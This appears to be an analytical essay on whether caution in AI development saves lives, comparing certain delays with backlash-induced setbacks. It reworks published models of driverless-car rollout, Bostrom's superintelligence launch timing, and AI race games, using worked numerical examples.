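This is true only if both kinds of delay postpone the same benefits. Suppose developers hold back their newest models but medical researchers keep using the existing ones, so half of the benefits still arrive on time. A year of caution then leads to 6.3 million deaths instead of 12.6 million. If a backlash would stop medical research with AI altogether, the accidents that caution prevents would have led to 1.175 × 12.6 million, or 14.8 million, deaths, and the case for caution is much stronger than the comparison in years suggests.

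The timing of an accident can have the opposite effect. Suppose it comes halfway through the rise, when AI is already preventing 10 percent of deaths, and the backlash freezes the share there until the setback ends. Patients keep the treatments they already have, so each year of setback leads to 6.3 million additional deaths. Each year of caution at the start still leads to 12.6 million, because it delays every treatment. The break-even setback therefore doubles from four years to eight, well above the mean of 4.7, so moving fast saves more lives in expectation. But if frightened patients also gave up treatments that AI had helped to design, the setback would lead to more deaths than this.

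### Which input is most worth researching?

The break-even setback is d ÷ Δp, as before, so it is easy to calculate for a range of values.

| Certain delay (d) | Δp = 0.02 | Δp = 0.1 | Δp = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 25 years | 5 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 year | 50 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 years | 100 years | 20 years | 6.7 years |
| 5 years | 250 years | 50 years | 16.7 years |

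If the mean setback is 4.7 years, caution saves time on average in only two of the twelve cases, where it lowers the accident probability by 0.3 and takes no more than a year. Half a year of caution that lowers the probability by 0.1 takes slightly more time than it saves. If the mean were ten years, at the top of the range suggested by past accidents, caution would save time in that case, and also where it takes two years and lowers the probability by 0.3. A reduction of 0.02 would not save time in any case in the table unless the mean setback lasted decades.

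In the worked example, speed becomes the better choice if d rises above 1.18 years, Δp falls below 0.21 or the mean setback falls below four years. Each threshold is about 15 percent from the input's estimate, so the most useful input to research is the one that could be furthest from its estimate, provided that research can reduce that uncertainty.

We can measure this by the time we would save if we learned an input's true value before choosing a path. The table below varies one input at a time, giving it two equally likely values that average to the original estimate.

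| Input | Possible values | Years caution saves overall | Average gain from knowing (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain delay (d) | 0.5 or 1.5 years | 0.68 or −0.33 | 0.16 |
| Chance that a setback lasts 30 years | 2% or 18% | −0.39 or 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Risk reduction (Δp) | 0.1 or 0.4 | −0.53 or 0.88 | 0.27 |

Without knowing Δp, we would choose caution, which saves an average of 0.175 years compared with always choosing speed. If we knew Δp, we would choose speed when it was 0.1, saving nothing, and caution when it was 0.4, saving 0.88 years. The average saving would then be 0.44 years, so knowing Δp would save about 0.27 more years on average.

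The ranking depends on invented ranges, but there are good reasons to expect a wide range for Δp. Developers largely choose d and can measure it as they go. Past accidents give at least a rough range for the setback length, and more research is unlikely to reveal how often the world abandons a technology for 30 years. By contrast, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. The paper also shows that a regulator's choice of rule determines which input stays uncertain. Fixing how companies divide their computing power makes the delay predictable but leaves the risk uncertain, while capping the risk makes the delay depend on how well the safety research goes.

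Some evidence about Δp would be fairly easy to collect. Companies could record which serious faults they find only after release, and whether a few more months of testing would have caught them. If longer testing would have missed most of them, Δp is probably closer to 0.02 than to 0.3.

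## Checking published estimates for missing terms

Published estimates of the losses from caution often leave out part of the comparison, which has the same effect as setting it to zero. Readers can look for the missing parts by asking four questions.

1. Can the fast path cause an accident that sets the technology back, and how likely is that (p_F)?
2. How many years later would the benefits arrive (L)?
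3. How much of the risk does caution remove, and how much remains (Δp and p_C)?
4. Could the cautious path take longer than planned (q × M)?

Leaving out the first two terms favours speed, and leaving out the remaining risk or an overrun favours caution. A gap doesn't always make the conclusion wrong, because the missing term may be too small to matter. Putting in a rough value for the term shows whether it changes the answer.

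Three well-known models omit different terms. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) estimated how many lives driverless cars could save. Bostrom looked for the best time to launch superintelligence. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied a race between AI developers who can save time by skipping safety work.

| Model | Accident that causes a setback | Setback length | Risk that caution removes | Overrun |
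|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra and Groves | No | No | Fewer crashes, but no change in the chance of a backlash | No |
| Bostrom | No, only a catastrophe at launch | No | Yes, a fixed share each year | In words, but not in the formula |
| Han and colleagues | Yes | No, an accident takes everything | Yes, all of it | No |

### Driverless cars

Kalra and Groves worked at RAND, an American research organisation. Users of their model choose how fast travel grows, how quickly people switch to driverless cars, how safe those cars are at first and how safe they become, whether older ones can be upgraded, and how safe ordinary cars become. The model then calculates road deaths in each year with and without driverless cars. Kalra and Groves stress that it doesn't predict any of the inputs.

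RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports results from a model run on 500 sets of assumptions. Introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in the long term under every set, and in the short term under most. Two scenarios for the United States show the size of the difference.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
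| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% safer than an average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars reach 80% of all travel | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths here and has very little benefit. Driverless cars improve with experience on the road, so cars introduced early are about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before cars introduced late go on sale. This is the learning by use that Gans described. If developers could make the cars equally safe without putting them on the road, waiting would at least avoid the crashes of the first 15 years.

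The model counts the deaths from those crashes but not their effect on how people feel about the cars. Kalra told RAND that a backlash after a crash, even one involving a fairly safe car, could "grind the industry to a halt" and might lead to the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right time to introduce the cars was probably between the two extremes. She had given a similar warning in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), almost two years before the model came out.

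To add a backlash to the two scenarios, suppose early introduction has a probability p of causing one that prevents it from saving any lives, and late introduction causes no backlash. Early introduction then saves (1 − p) × 1.1 million lives on average, which is fewer than the 580,000 saved by late introduction when p is above about 47 percent.

That is the worst kind of backlash. If the backlash instead delayed the cars by 20 years, the country would save 580,000 lives, roughly the same as if it had waited. Early introduction would then save 1.1 million lives if all went well and 580,000 if it didn't, so waiting could not be the better choice, however likely the backlash was. This is an example of the rule that caution can help only if the setback is longer than the delay. In an intermediate case, where a backlash left 300,000 lives saved, waiting would be better if the probability of the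 backlash were above 65 percent.

The 47 percent figure also depends on stopping the count in 2070. Suppose that after 2070 the cars save 30,000 lives a year on either schedule. By 2100 the total lives saved are 2 million and 1.48 million. The gap is still 520,000, but the loss from a permanent backlash almost doubles, so a probability above 26 percent reverses the result. As with the cap on setback length, a later cut-off gives more weight to permanent losses.

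Both figures assume that nearly perfect cars would never provoke a backlash. If there were a 10 percent chance of a backlash that kept them from saving any lives, the threshold for 2070 would rise from 47 to 53 percent. The late scenario also needs an overrun term, because RAND's 2016 commentary warned that perfection might be unattainable or too expensive. If there were a 20 percent chance that the cars never met the standard, waiting would save only 464,000 lives on average, and the threshold would be 58 percent.

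The chance of a backlash that ends the industry probably depends on how many people the cars kill while they are still new. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars did 1 percent of the driving for a year, there would be about 333 deaths in their crashes if they were 10 percent safer than human drivers, and 37 if they were 90 percent safer. If each death has the same small chance of ending the industry for good, the two schedules save the same number of lives by 2070 when that chance is about 1 in 460. Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018 did not end the industry, but one death is too little evidence to distinguish a chance of 1 in 460 from 1 in 4,600.

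Kalra's preference for something in between also makes sense once the model includes a backlash. Suppose that cars introduced in 2030 would save 840,000 lives, halfway between the two totals, and that the chance of a ruinous backlash, using invented figures, is 40 percent for cars introduced in 2020, 15 percent in 2030 and 5 percent in 2040. The average savings are then 660,000, 714,000 and 551,000 lives, so 2030 is the best of the three dates. The original model could not produce this result because in it, waiting did not reduce the risk of a backlash.

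Choosing the date this way is difficult in practice because proving that driverless cars are safe takes so much driving. The 2016 commentary calculated that they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. Regulators may therefore have to either wait years for proof or allow thousands of cars on the road before knowing how safe they are.

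### Superintelligence as surgery

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. People alive today will live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. Bostrom supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch now or never, and a failed launch would kill everyone, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of failure was below 97 percent. That limit falls to 33 percent if superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives.

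He then lets people choose when to launch. Safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe, C, by a fixed proportion each year. If the launch happens after t years, the average person alive today can expect to live for

(1 − e^(−m × t)) ÷ m + e^(−m × t) × (1 − C) × 1,400 years

where m is the death rate before the launch. Bostrom sets m at 0.025, or 2.5 percent a year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years. The first part of the formula is the time people live before the launch. The second part is the share of people still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

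In each year of waiting, about 2.5 percent of people die who might have lived for centuries, although some of them would have died in a failed launch anyway. In exchange, C falls. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, it is worth waiting until C has fallen to about 19 percent. If it removes half, it is worth waiting until C is about 3 percent. The formula gives these waiting times:

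| Chance of catastrophe if launched now | 1% of risk removed per year | 10% per year | 50% per year | 90% per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | No wait | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

In later versions, Bostrom assumed that safety work would speed up once researchers had the finished system to study, and he added tests that dangerous systems tend to fail. With these changes, the best pause after the system was ready was often a few months or years. But in all these versions, the launch can go wrong only by killing people on a huge scale, and a failed test leads to more safety work without causing any backlash.

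### Adding an accident that people survive

Suppose that launching a year early adds a 10 percent chance of an accident that kills few people directly but leads to a backlash, and that the backlash postpones superintelligence by 11 years. At a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, about 24 percent of the people alive at the start die during those 11 years. Because the backlash has a 10 percent chance of happening, the expected deaths from it are about 2.4 percent of those people. If the launch is instead delayed by a year, 2.5 percent die during that year, so the expected number of deaths is about the same either way.

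With d = 1 and Δp = 0.1, the basic inequality gives a break-even setback of 10 years instead. The results differ because Bostrom counts only people alive now. As they die, further delay affects fewer of them, so the later years of a setback do less harm than the first.

| Setback length | Existing people who die waiting | Risk reduction needed to justify a year of caution | The same, from the basic inequality |
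|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12% | 21 points | 20 points |
| 10 years | 22% | 11 points | 10 points |
| 20 years | 39% | 6.3 points | 5 points |
| 30 years | 53% | 4.7 points | 3.3 points |
| Permanent | 100% | 2.5 points | Any reduction |

The last row avoids the problem of infinite delays, because existing people can lose at most what they stood to gain, even under a permanent ban. A year of caution is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a ban by 2.5 percentage points.

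An accident term can also change the best launch date. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent and safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year. The best wait under the formula is then zero. Suppose there is also a 30 percent chance of a survivable accident that causes a ten-year setback, and safety work reduces that risk at the same rate. Each percentage point of accident risk counts for about a fifth as much as a point of catastrophe risk, so the total is equivalent to a 21 percent chance of catastrophe. The best wait rises modestly, from zero to about 16 months.

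The 2.5 percent death rate is also too high for short waits. Bostrom's own figure of about 62 million deaths a year is only 0.8 percent of the world's population. He used the higher rate because it gives the right average lifespan if the risk of death never changes with age. But most people are young enough that few of them will die in the next few years, so the model overstates deaths during a short wait by a factor of about three. With a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and 10 percent yearly progress, a rate of 0.8 percent would lengthen the best wait from eight months to almost 11 years. The true best wait would be slightly shorter because today's population would age in the meantime.

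This correction matters a great deal when the alternative to waiting is a risk of extinction, but hardly at all when the alternative is a setback. A lower death rate means fewer deaths in every year of delay, whatever the reason for the delay. For a 10-point risk reduction, the break-even setback is 11.3 years at a death rate of 2.5 percent and 10.4 years at 0.8 percent.

### What the critics of Bostrom's model dispute

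In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the model leaves out future generations and reduces what people want to the length and quality of their own lives. He points out that under the model, an immediate launch is sometimes the best choice even when the chance of killing everyone is 95 percent. This happens when safety work makes almost no progress, so waiting achieves nothing.

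Bostrom states in his paper that he considers only the interests of existing people and that his results don't by themselves support any policy. He has since told critics that he doesn't think this is the correct moral view, but that it is worth working out as part of a larger one. Häggström expected this kind of defence and found it unsatisfactory. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, because policymakers may treat it as advice.

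The objection about future generations is decisive if an accident could cause extinction, since none of those generations would then exist. It matters much less to the choice between a delay and a survivable setback. Counting people born during the wait keeps the number waiting roughly constant, so each year of delay does about the same harm and the break-even setback returns to ten years. Someone who rejects the moral basis of Bostrom's paper can therefore reach almost the same answer to this narrower question.

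Other critics say the model gives too little weight to medicine that could lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such medicine would justify waiting longer. In one version, he let the death rate before launch fall to the level he expects after it. The best pauses became longer, but not dramatically unless he also used a low discount rate.

Häggström's complaint about consent may matter more for a backlash. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. People who had no say in a gamble will probably be angrier if it goes wrong. If so, launching without consent would make a setback more likely and perhaps longer, even when launching is the best choice under the formula.

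### A race in which accidents cost everything

Han and colleagues included the risk of an accident in their basic model, in which two teams race to build a powerful AI system. A careful team works at normal speed and has no accidents. A team that skips safety work moves s times as fast but has a probability p of an accident that destroys all its gains.

When the final prize is large and fairly close, the smaller profits along the way hardly matter. If both teams are careful, they finish together and share the prize. If both hurry, they finish s times as fast, but each has a probability p of an accident that loses its share. Hurrying therefore multiplies each team's expected gain per unit of time by (1 − p) × s, so both do better by being careful when p is above 1 − 1/s.

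Care doesn't necessarily spread, though, because a team that hurries while the other is careful takes the whole prize. Han and colleagues simulated a population in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better. Care wins out only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). They call the range between the two values the dilemma zone, where hurrying takes over even though everyone would be better off if all were careful.

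If skipping safety work makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the zone runs from 33 percent (1 − 1/1.5) to 78 percent (1 − 1/4.5). The table shows one team's average gain when the accident probability is 60 percent, counting the whole prize won at normal speed as 1.

| | The other team is careful | The other team hurries |
|---|---|---|
| This team is careful | 0.5 | 0 |
| This team hurries | 0.6 | 0.3 |

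Each team does better by hurrying, whatever the other team does. But if both hurry, each gets 0.3 instead of the 0.5 it would get if both were careful. With five teams, the zone extends up to 94 percent because a single reckless team can take the prize from all the others.

So a high chance of disaster doesn't guarantee that developers will slow down. But Han and colleagues don't recommend rules in every case. When p is below 33 percent, hurrying is better for everyone, and when it is above 78 percent, teams become careful without rules. If the prize is very far away, profits from ordinary products matter more, and they found cases in which teams were too careful for the common good.

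These thresholds can't be used for setbacks that only delay the benefits. In the model, the team that causes an accident loses everything, and the model doesn't include how long society waits afterwards. Suppose careful development takes six years and hurried development takes four. If an accident has probability p and would delay everyone's benefits by L years, hurrying takes 4 + p × L years on average, so careful development is faster when p is above 2 ÷ L. The threshold is 20 percent for a ten-year setback and 40 percent for a five-year setback. The model's 33 percent threshold matches only a six-year setback.

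The authors acknowledge part of this gap. They write that unsafe behaviour could lengthen the race itself, and that the time needed may also depend on how much people trust AI, but they left both effects for later work. The model also favours caution too much in one respect, because careful teams never have accidents in it, which makes p_C zero in the inequality.

### When all firms share the backlash

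In the basic race, only the reckless team suffers the consequences of its accident, but a backlash against AI could also hit developers who had been careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this a collective action problem, in which an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the whole sector. Even though all firms share this threat, each can have too little reason to be more careful.

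Suppose three firms are equally likely to cause an accident that would stop all of them for ten years. If any one firm spends an extra year on care, the chance of that accident falls by five percentage points. A firm that does this alone loses a year and avoids only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 years of expected delay, so no firm has a reason to go first. If all three did it, the chance would fall by 15 points. Each firm would then lose one year and avoid 1.5 years of expected delay, a net gain of half a year.

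Competition weakens a firm's incentive to be careful when an accident would stop every firm at once. The firm responsible would not fall behind its rivals, and they would share the harm from its carelessness, but it would bear the full burden of being careful. A driverless car company has a stronger incentive. When Cruise lost its permits, Waymo could win its customers, so a company in that industry has good reason to fear losing its own permits.

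Han and colleagues also tested a shared accident, which takes everything from the careful team too. When the prize was close, sharing did not change their thresholds, because a careful team racing against a reckless one has already lost the prize and has little left to lose. Sharing made recklessness more common when the prize was far away. One of their strategies starts careful and then copies the other team's last move. With their main values, and if nobody ever catches teams skipping safety work, this strategy prevails over constant hurrying when the accident probability is above 25 percent. If the accident is shared, the probability has to be above 50 percent.

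Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified the same problem for three AI companies. The shared loss is again a catastrophe that destroys every company's prospects. Gan calculated how much the total hazard would have to fall when all three companies spend an extra month on development for them to choose to do so.

| Who decides | Hazard reduction needed for one more month |
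|---|---|
| One rule for all three companies | 0.25% |
| Each company separately, if arriving first brought no advantage | 0.75% |
| Each company separately, racing for a prize | 8.3% |

The second figure is three times the first because a company that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard. The race for the prize accounts for the rest of the gap between the first figure and the third. Gan set the strength of that race so that the companies would develop AI at an assumed speed, and assumed a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at that speed. If the chance is 25 percent, the third figure falls to 1.7 percent. The exact numbers therefore mean little, but in both cases competing companies require a month's delay to add several times as much safety as they would if they decided together.

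A backlash would probably restrain racing companies even less than a catastrophe would, since they would expect to return to business afterwards. At Gan's 3 percent annual discount rate, a ten-year halt would cost a company about 26 percent of the value of its future profits. If the same rule applied to all companies, a month's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a ten-year halt by about one percentage point. By the same rough conversion, racing companies would need a reduction of more than 30 points.

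An estimate of p_F should therefore not assume that firms will avoid a disaster just because it would ruin them all. One responsible firm doesn't solve the problem either. In Gan's main example, if one company slows down as much as a common rule would require, its rivals slow down only a little, and the reduction in total risk is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve.

Fear of a shared disaster can still hold firms back somewhat. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a game between two firms in which a disaster would permanently end the profits of both. In one pattern of play, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of what current safety measures can handle, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. The firm that is behind always races. If the two are level, both pause unless they have gone too far beyond what is safe.

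Making each firm pay for its own accidents may not be enough. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which the risk fell only on the player who took it, yet players who fell behind still turned to unsafe choices. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and their game was much simpler than real competition. An insurer can charge a reckless firm more because it expects larger claims, but those claims usually cover the damage from the accident, not the years that other firms, or patients waiting for a cure, would lose to the backlash.
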